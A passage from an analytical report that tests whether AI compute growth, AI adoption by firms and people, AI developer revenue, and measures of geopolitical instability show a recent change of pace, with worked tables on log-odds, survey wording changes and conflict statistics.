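| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 23% | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 91% | 3.1-fold |

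Growth in spending roughly halved in 2025, but growth in computing power fell much less, because buyers switched to Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips. (The 3.1-fold figure is higher than the 2.7-fold given earlier partly because it uses a different measure of chip speed.) Between early 2023 and mid-2024, by contrast, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year, so almost all the growth in computing power came from larger budgets.

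Prices matter even more to companies that rent chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If it paid 30 percent more for every chip-hour, the money would buy only about 2.3 times as many chip-hours as in 2025. The real effect is probably smaller, because not all of OpenAI's contracts will have followed the market price.

Delivery also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if chips take one quarter to start working after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. A company that doubles its construction budget today may therefore add little computing power next year.

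Some spending adds no computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's costs jumped, but the chips already existed and only changed users. Adding that rent to the owner's spending on building the sites counts the same chips twice. Capital spending also covers buildings and networks, and part of the computing power that Google and Meta buy goes to choosing which advertisements and videos to show users.

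Even the growth rate of chip capacity depends on how analysts measure it. By one count, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold. A chart that switched from the first measure to the second would show an acceleration caused entirely by the change of measure.

### Missing estimates and limits on supply

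The steady growth in training compute is least certain after early 2025, the period that matters most here. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find out which training methods worked before committing to a very large run. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research already took most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. The largest training run can therefore stop growing while a company's total compute quadruples.

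The largest known training run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have passed 4 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. No published estimate confirms or rules out a run of that size, because developers of closed models rarely disclose the figures. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a fourfold spread that equals about ten months of growth at that rate. Outsiders therefore could not detect a moderate speed-up or slowdown since early 2025.

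Physical limits make a large hidden speed-up unlikely. Epoch AI reviewed every known data centre that could plausibly become the largest by 2028, through expansion or new construction, and concluded that the record for data centre size was unlikely to grow faster than its current trend. Developers can link several sites for one training run, but this is still uncommon. Memory may also be a constraint. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, though both scarcity and the larger amount of memory on each chip could have raised that share.

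Money is running short too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow to cover the gap, but their capital spending can't grow faster than their income indefinitely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, which also has a limit. Together they probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total. To keep quadrupling, they would then need capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

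Developers have also made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Runs become uneconomic beyond roughly nine months, a limit developers may reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

The first premise is probably false for compute in recent years. The clear change in the growth rate of training compute came around 2010, and the surge in chip sales in 2023 was followed by slower growth. A moderate change in the growth of the largest training runs since early 2025 could have gone unnoticed, but the published figures for chips, data centres and capital spending show no acceleration in 2025 or 2026. If the pace of compute growth changes over the next few years, limits on sites, cash and training time make a slowdown more likely than a speed-up.

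## Diffusion: S-curves, changed survey questions and mixed totals

The share of people or firms that use AI can't pass 100 percent, whereas compute has no such fixed ceiling. The share's growth rate must therefore fall eventually, even if the way AI spreads doesn't change. A test for a change of pace in diffusion has to separate a change in how AI spreads from the slowdown that occurs as fewer non-users remain.

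### Log-odds

The standard model of diffusion is the logistic S-curve. In it, adoption spreads from users to non-users, so it speeds up as users multiply and slows down as non-users run out. The equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where x is the number of users, K is the maximum number of users and r is the growth rate when there are few users.

An exponential that starts level with this curve exceeds it by a factor of 1 / (1 − x/K), a lead of only 5 percent when x reaches a twentieth of the ceiling K. Rounding a company's user count to the nearest hundred million could hide a gap that small.

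A logistic curve becomes a straight line when adoption is plotted as the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the number of users divided by the number of remaining non-users, x / (K − x), and their logarithm is r(t − s), where r is the slope of the line and s is the date of the inflection point. A bend in the line means that the underlying pace has changed. The table shows a share that starts at 10 percent, with a ceiling of 100 percent and r fixed at 0.5 a year.

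| Year | Share | Gain in points | Growth rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | | | −2.2 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 5.5 | 55% | −1.7 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 7.7 | 50% | −1.2 |
| 3 | 33.2% | 10.0 | 43% | −0.7 |
| 4 | 45.1% | 11.8 | 36% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 57.5% | 12.4 | 28% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 69.1% | 11.5 | 20% | 0.8 |

Diffusion here appears to accelerate for four years when measured in percentage points, although its growth rate falls from the start. The log-odds rise by 0.5 every year.

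The method requires a ceiling on adoption, which is a guess for most products. If the guess is too low, the last part of the line bends upward because the estimated number of remaining non-users shrinks too quickly. It is best to try several ceilings and trust only the results that appear with all of them.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has published a count of ChatGPT's weekly users every few months since 2023. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists these counts. The next table shows the yearly pace between five of them, calculated with ceilings of 5 billion and 2 billion people.

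| Period | Weekly users | Growth per year | Log-odds per year, ceiling 5 billion | Log-odds per year, ceiling 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to December 2024 | 100 to 300 million | 2.8-fold | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | 300 to 800 million | 3.2-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| October 2025 to August 2026 | 800 million to 1 billion | 1.3-fold | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| the next 60 days | 1 to 1.2 billion | 3.0-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 |

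ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after October 2025, and saturation doesn't explain it. The log-odds grow more slowly after that date with both ceilings. Only a ceiling just above 1 billion would keep them on a straight line, and ChatGPT has since passed that number. OpenAI had expected the earlier pace to last. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

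OpenAI advertises the growth in the last row. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google’s*, quotes the company's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million users in each of two successive 30-day periods. But the interval is short, and the user counts at both ends are rounded milestones. If "more than 1 billion" meant 1.08 billion, the annualised growth would be about 1.9-fold instead of 3-fold. September is also when students return to class. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still giving the figure as more than 1.2 billion on December 2. Over the fourteen months from October 2025 to that date, users grew about 1.4-fold a year, less than half as fast as in the period before.

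OpenAI also switched measures. In June it announced a billion monthly users, a count that includes people who visited only once that month. Plotting the June figure on the same line as the weekly counts makes growth appear to stop in the summer and then take off.

### The Census Bureau's changed question

The best record of AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". EIG, a Washington think tank, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025.

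In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to 17 percent. Firms that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping had correctly answered no to the old question but could now answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two other economists, attributes the jump to the wording. European data support this explanation. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales.

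Treated separately, the two series don't show the very sharp acceleration that appears when a chart joins them. The later figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's results for all employers.

| Period | Share of firms | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to September 2025, old question | 4.6% to 10% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
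| November 2025 to October 2026, new question | 17.3% to 24.6% | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| September 2025 to October 2026, series joined | 10% to 24.6% | 14 | 1.0 |

Measured in log-odds, AI adoption grew at the same pace under each question, and the pace appears to double only when the two series are joined. Even without the false jump between them, the yearly gain in percentage points more than doubled. A logistic curve produces much of that increase by itself, because it gains more points per year as the share rises towards 50%, and the broader question starts from a higher share. This comparison assumes that the new wording multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor at every date. That factor would have changed over time if firms took up AI in their offices much earlier or later than in production.

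Growth was less even than the averages suggest. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, searched the old series for a break and found the best fit in late August 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Starting from EIG's figures, the yearly gain in log-odds rose from about 0.25 to 0.6, so the S-curve doesn't explain the increase. Poleg calls the break exploratory because the errors in successive surveys are related and because he searched for the date.

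Growth in the new series also seems to speed up. The fitted slope is 0.39 a year in log-odds over the first twelve surveys, up to mid-April 2026, and 0.65 over the last twelve. A Chow test at that midpoint gives F = 6.1, above the 5 percent threshold of 3.49. But that threshold is too lenient, since the Bureau surveys the same firms again every twelve weeks, and less than a year of data can't show whether adoption always picks up in autumn. In order, the four estimates are 0.25, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.65. Adoption by firms probably sped up in 2024, but its growth has since fluctuated around a steady pace, and it is too early to say whether the latest rise will last.

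Comparing actual AI use with firms' earlier plans gives a second check. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use in June matched this. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), planned use was 20 to 23 percent in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. Actual use rose from 20.6 to 24.6 percent between June and early October, so firms were at most slightly ahead of their plans.

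This survey has also produced a false slowdown. A widely seen chart from September 2025, drawn by the investment firm Apollo, showed AI use at the largest companies beginning to fall (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Under the new question, the share of these companies using AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. The Bureau then changed the wording again, because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The share of all firms using AI was 24.6 percent before this change, 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new name and 25.0 percent in the next, so the change made little visible difference.

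Switching sources can distort a trend even more than changing a survey question. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from the payments company Ramp and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for any AI use. Weighting firms by size also changes the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more.

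### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide who used a generative AI tool at least once during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 16.3 percent for the second half of 2025 and 17.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) gives 18.8 percent for the second quarter.

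Worldwide use grew steadily across the three editions, by a third of a point a month. The second gain was smaller than the first, 1.0 points against 1.5, because it took place over a shorter time. The first edition's figure covers half a year, and its midpoint is four and a half months before that of the second. The midpoints of the second and third are three months apart.

AI use varies widely between countries. More than 70 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the United States ranked 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0 percent. The average is 28.8 percent in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap is widening.

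Part of the widening gap between North and South comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The yearly gain in percentage points is proportional to the share of users times the share of non-users, so a country gains fastest when half its people have adopted. With the same underlying pace, the North at 28.8 percent would gain about one and a half times as many points as the South at 16.2 percent. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reported that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. If that compares gains in points, the North does have a faster underlying pace, but the difference is much smaller than the reported figure suggests.

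A world average also mixes countries at different stages of adoption. It can rise smoothly while adoption levels off in the leading countries and speeds up in others. It could accelerate if a few populous countries reached the steep part of their S-curves at the same time, even if every country stayed on its existing curve.

### When the total accelerates and the parts do not

This effect of mixing is clearest in revenue. For example, one firm might have revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold a year.

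| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total | Firm B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | | 9% |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold | 22% |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9-fold | 45% |
| 3 | 428.75 | 1,000 | 1,428.75 | 6.4-fold | 70% |

Neither firm's growth rate increases, but the total's annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 6.4-fold. The total's growth factor is the average of the two firms' growth factors, weighted by their shares of the total at the start of the year. In the first year, that is 0.91 × 3.5 + 0.09 × 10 = 4.1.

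If each part of a total grows continuously at its own constant rate, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by size. A variance can't be negative, so the total always accelerates unless all the parts grow at the same rate. The acceleration fades as the fastest-growing part comes to make up nearly all of the total.

Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI developers, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The increase from 3.2-fold to 4.7-fold looks much like the one in the table. The increase to 8-fold is too large to come only from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Anthropic had at most about 38 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025, so with OpenAI growing 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their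 total would have grown less than sixfold.

The accounts Anthropic published in autumn 2026 for its stock market listing show where the rest came from. The figures below combine those in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
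| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth did accelerate for two quarters, then returned almost exactly to its old rate. Had revenue grown 48 percent in every quarter, it would have been about $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The actual figure was 2.6 times as high. On these numbers, the surge left revenue much higher but did not lastingly raise its growth rate. Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million, and that without them growth would still have been only 52 percent.

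OpenAI may be accelerating just as Anthropic slows. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous one and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that quarterly rate, it would grow about fivefold in a year.

Todd had asked whether Anthropic, once it caught up with OpenAI, would keep growing faster or slow to OpenAI's rate. In the third quarter the two companies grew at nearly the same rate, so combining them no longer added to the growth of their total. Together they took in about $27 billion, up from roughly $18 billion in the second quarter. That is annualised growth of about 4.7-fold, the same as Todd's figure for all of 2025. The third quarter doesn't show the acceleration of early 2026, though one quarter is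 weak evidence of a trend.

The two companies' revenues can't simply be added together, either. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, so the combined figure gives Anthropic too much weight. Annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, is even less precise. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives two figures for OpenAI at the end of September, $50 billion and $70 billion. Someone who compared an earlier figure of the first kind with a later one of the second would mistake the difference between the two measures for 40 percent growth.

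The diffusion measures also show no common date at which diffusion as a whole changed pace. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew faster than ever, ChatGPT's user numbers rose unusually slowly, and the share of people worldwide who use AI grew at the same pace as before. These records are compatible because a few firms that already use AI can spend far more on it without adding any users.

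### How fast, and how deep

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades. Once a capable model exists, someone still has to build products on it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires caution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the spread of the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they had rearranged their buildings and work around it, which took about forty years.

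The best-known evidence that AI is spreading quickly comes from a national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, they found that almost 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They also note that, according to the same survey, AI assisted at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

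Bick and colleagues show that the narrow Census question caused most of the gap between the 5 to 7 percent of firms that said they used AI and the 35 to 40 percent of American workers who did. The low Census figures had seemed to support the slow view. The finding weakens the claim that firms lag far behind their workers, but it provides little information about how much either group does with AI.

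Surveys of how deeply firms use AI mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that use among small firms that had taken a Goldman Sachs business course rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026. Only 15 percent had fully built AI into their core operations, and because these firms had volunteered for the course, they are probably keener than most.

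AI use is getting deeper, though. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 percent in two years. Figures from only two dates aren't enough to tell whether deeper use has sped up.

Both views can be right because they describe different kinds of adoption. A person can try a chatbot in a minute, while reorganising a hospital takes years. Neither view depends on a recent change of pace. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a burst of new users may pass without much effect on output. The executives themselves expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year.

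## Geopolitical stability: a series that spikes rather than grows

Most measures of geopolitical stability record its absence. The table gives recent values of six of them, from four well-known sources.

| Measure | Recent value | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical Risk index (1985–2019 average = 100) | 117 in February 2026 | 168 in January 2026 |
| Armed conflicts involving a state | 65 in 2025 | 61 in 2024, 59 in 2023 |
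| Armed conflicts between states | 8 in 2025 | 4 in 2024, 2 in 2023 |
| Deaths in organised violence | 244,600 in 2025 | 187,000 in 2024 |
| Global Peace Index, yearly change | 0.7 percent less peaceful in 2026 | 0.36 percent less peaceful in 2025 |
| Doomsday Clock | 85 seconds to midnight in 2026 | 89 in 2025, 90 in 2023 and 2024 |

### What each measure records

The Geopolitical Risk index is based on the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) uses ten newspapers for the version that starts in 1985 and three for a longer one that starts in 1900. The index spikes around the two world wars, the start of the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it reached its highest level in two decades (Dembik, 2022, *Chart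 of the Week*). The values for early 2026 come from *Geopolitical Risk Indices* (2026), an unsigned compilation for investors, and are less reliable than figures taken directly from the index's publisher.

The index measures newspaper attention, which can differ from danger. Caldara and Iacoviello say that their country indices capture the American perspective, so a war that American newspapers ignore will barely affect them. Searching for keywords also picks up irrelevant articles. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) reduces this problem by using a language model to read and rate about five million articles.

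The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts fighting that involves at least one government as a conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year, and as a war if it kills at least 1,000. The number of conflicts therefore gives a border clash with thirty deaths the same weight as the invasion of Ukraine, and leaves out a nuclear stand-off without fighting. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992.

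Deaths show how severe the fighting is, but a single event can dominate the total. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 187,000, so deaths rose by about 57,600 in 2025. Deliberate killings of civilians rose more than fivefold, to 76,500, an increase of at least 61,000, so all other deaths combined must have fallen slightly. Uppsala's researchers attribute the rise in civilian killings mainly to massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

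The Global Peace Index covers more than relations between states. Vision of Humanity's *What is the Global Peace Index?* lists 23 indicators in three areas: conflict, militarisation, and safety within countries. Crime and political repression can lower a country's score even if its relations with its neighbours are excellent. The world figure is an average of 163 countries, so a confrontation between two great powers may barely change it.

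According to Kabar's *GPI 2026* (2026), 99 countries became less peaceful in the latest edition and 62 more peaceful, and 119 are less peaceful than in 2008. The trend chart in the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) makes the decline in peacefulness look large because its axis runs only from 1.95 to 2.25, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score can have changed by at most about 15 percent since 2008. It is unclear how long the decline has lasted. Vision of Humanity called the fall in the 2025 edition the sixth in a row, but Kabar calls the fall in the 2026 edition the twelfth. Both counts can be right only if the publisher revised earlier scores or changed how it counts.

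Every year the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges how many seconds before midnight, its symbol for global catastrophe, to set the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) says the board consults sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. No formula connects the setting to data, so nobody can calculate how much a given war or treaty should move the hands.

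The Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, six minutes in 2010 and 90 seconds in 2023. The 2026 setting was the closest to midnight ever, but the time left had shrunk by only about 2 percent a year since 2023, compared with about 10 percent a year between 2010 and 2023.

The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists AI among the board's reasons for moving the Clock's hands. Citing the Clock as evidence that the world became less stable as AI advanced therefore partly counts AI twice.

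### Why the series doesn't match the AI trends

Most measures of instability can't keep doubling for many years as compute can, because they have upper limits. A share of newspaper articles can't exceed 100 percent, a Global Peace Index score can't exceed 5, and the Doomsday Clock can't go past midnight. The number of conflicts between states did double twice, from two to four to eight, but at that pace it would exceed a hundred by 2029.

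Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If such conflicts were independent and an average of four were active each year, there would be eight or more about once in twenty years. With an average of two, that would happen about once in nine hundred years. The count for 2025 is therefore hard to reconcile with the low level of 2023 but not with that of 2024. But the conflicts are not independent, because Israel's fights with Iran and with Syria are connected and a long war counts again every year, so high counts are less surprising than this calculation suggests.

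Stability can be inverted in several ways so that it rises with the other three series, and the choice of method can affect whether the curve seems to level off or accelerate. Suppose the Clock moved from 90 seconds to 45. A chart of the seconds lost since the end of the Cold War would show a small rise of 45 after an earlier rise of 930. A chart of one divided by the seconds left would show a rise larger than the entire earlier rise since the end of the Cold War.

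Some measures do change slowly enough to show a trend. *Assessing structural geopolitical risk* describes an index that combines conditions within each country with conditions in other countries, weighted by their geographic and ideological closeness. The index has risen steadily since the late 2000s and by 2025 had reached a level comparable to the late Cold War. The Institute for Economics and Peace also dates what it calls the "Great Fragmentation" of the international system to the late 2000s. If these measures are right, stability has been declining for well over a decade, and the index's steady rise does not suggest a sudden change in the 2020s.

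### Spike, level shift and slope change

A newspaper-based index nearly always jumps when a war starts, so we have to see what it does afterwards to know whether the world has changed more lastingly. Suppose the Geopolitical Risk index has been steady at 100. A spike would take it to 300, and the excess over 100 would then halve every two months. A level shift would take it to 150 and keep it there. A slope change would make it rise by two points every month.

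| | Spike | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the event | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Average of the first year | 156 | 150 | 111 |
| Average of the second year | 101 | 150 | 135 |
| Average of the third year | 100 | 150 | 159 |

The spike and the level shift have almost the same average in the first year, although the spike has nearly vanished by December. Anyone comparing only yearly averages will need the second year to tell them apart. The slope change looks small at first but is the largest of the three by the third year, and is the only one that matches this report's definition of a regime change.

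The spikes could also become more frequent. One spike of this size every year would keep the yearly average near 157, although the index would fall to about 105 before each new spike. Two evenly spaced spikes a year would keep the average near 214, and the index would fall only to about 140 between them. In both cases, the yearly average would rise much more than the level in the quietest months, so it is useful to compare both measures before and after a supposed break.

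The index rose and fell sharply in early 2026. January began with the abduction of Venezuela's president, which State Street's *Why various market risk metrics tell different stories* (2026) lists among the year's first major geopolitical events. The monthly value was 168 in January and 117 in February, and the daily index was 369 on March 1. Extending a chart by one day, from the end of February to March 1, would therefore change the apparent trend from easing tension to crisis. The February value was only 17 percent above the average for 1985 to 2019, which is evidence against a large permanent shift after 2022, but one quiet month is not enough to rule out a smaller shift.

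The index's two components also differed. In February, the component that tracks threats was at 150, while the one that tracks actual events was at 84, below its long-run average. Whether stability appears to have declined can therefore depend on which component is used.

### The dispute over the long peace

Researchers have argued for years over whether a much longer record, that of war, contains a break. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, a period historians call the "long peace". This could reflect a real change or just luck. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, argues that violence has declined over the centuries and that the long peace is part of a real change.

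Luck is a serious possibility because war deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely large events are much more common than in a bell curve. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that, among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance of a war with more than x deaths falls roughly as x to the power −0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Most periods will look fairly peaceful, but a single war can kill more people than all the others of its century combined.

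Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only after about 280 years. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data were evidence neither for nor against a structural change.

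Clauset used better data on a shorter period, covering the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823 to 1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914 to 1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940 to 2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The long peace looks remarkable next to the years of the world wars but ordinary next to the century before them. (The row for 1823 to 1913 follows from subtracting the war-torn years from Clauset's total for 1823 to 1939.)

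Clauset tested this by simulation. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so that the risk of a large war never changed. About 62 percent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as free of large wars as the real one. The figure is this high largely because the stretch could fall anywhere in the record. For a 64-year period fixed in advance, with large wars arriving at a constant average rate, the chance of five or fewer large wars is only about 15 percent. Break tests have the same problem, since a date chosen after looking at the data needs stronger evidence.

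Clauset then extended the post-war pattern into the future to find how long it would have to last before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), a summary of his 2018 study, puts this at "at least another 100–140 years". Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset says his test can rule out only a dramatic change after 1945, not a smaller one. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he added that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need less time.

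In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched two datasets for changes at unknown dates and did find them, around 1910 and 1950, with other possible changes in the 1830s and 1994. Their results support a more peaceful period after 1950, but mainly because they mark out the years of the world wars as exceptional. When they created 600 artificial wars with one change in the middle, most of the standard methods they tried failed to find exactly one change. They warn that researchers who look for a break to support a hypothesis risk biasing the result.

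The result also depends on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline from 1947 only after this adjustment. Pinker prefers the adjusted figure because it approximates one person's risk of being killed. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as ever. Both calculations are legitimate, but the adjusted one measures how dangerous the world is for an individual, while the unadjusted one measures how often states fight large wars.

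*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements the sparse record of battle deaths with a series of word frequencies and dates the change to 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also possible. It assumes that both series changed at the same date. Combining them can sharpen the estimate if that assumption is true, but it can't show that the changes coincided, which defenders of a joint acceleration need to establish.

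### Claims of a break since 2022

The invasion of Ukraine is weak statistical evidence that large wars have become more likely. At the post-war rate of one large war every 12.8 years, there is about a 27 percent chance that at least one starts in any four-year period. A single war also cannot establish a more violent era if sixty years with few large wars are not enough to establish a more peaceful one. The invasion was still a disaster, and it may have changed how states behave.

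The number of smaller conflicts is more informative because an increase in common events can be detected much sooner than a decrease in rare ones. That number rose in 2024 and 2025. But there were only two conflicts between states in 2023, the year after the invasion, so this series does not support a break in 2022. The total number of conflicts involving a state grew by about 3 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, when it rose from 61 to 65. These figures are also subject to revision. Rustad (2026) writes in *Conflict Trends* that 65 is six more than any previous count, which would make the old record 59, but Uppsala University had earlier published 61 for 2024. Either the database changed or one of the statements is wrong, and the difference is half as large as the reported rise in 2025.

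Deaths are even less suitable for dating a break. Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of all battle deaths in 2025, which was the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The trend to 2025 also depends on the starting year, since deaths fell from their peak in the deadliest year but rose steeply from 2024.

The evidence indicates that the world is less stable than in the 2000s, with more fighting between states in the past two years, but it doesn't yet indicate a lasting change of pace. Several more years with the number of conflicts between states near eight would be good evidence of a level shift. For a slope change, the number would have to keep rising.

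### What connects the series to AI

AI has become an important part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In October 2022, the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, in order to preserve a technological and military advantage. It has since tightened some of these rules and relaxed others. The restrictions reflect distrust between the two governments, but they are not acts of war, so UCDP does not count them. Competition over chips also makes Taiwan more important to both countries, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

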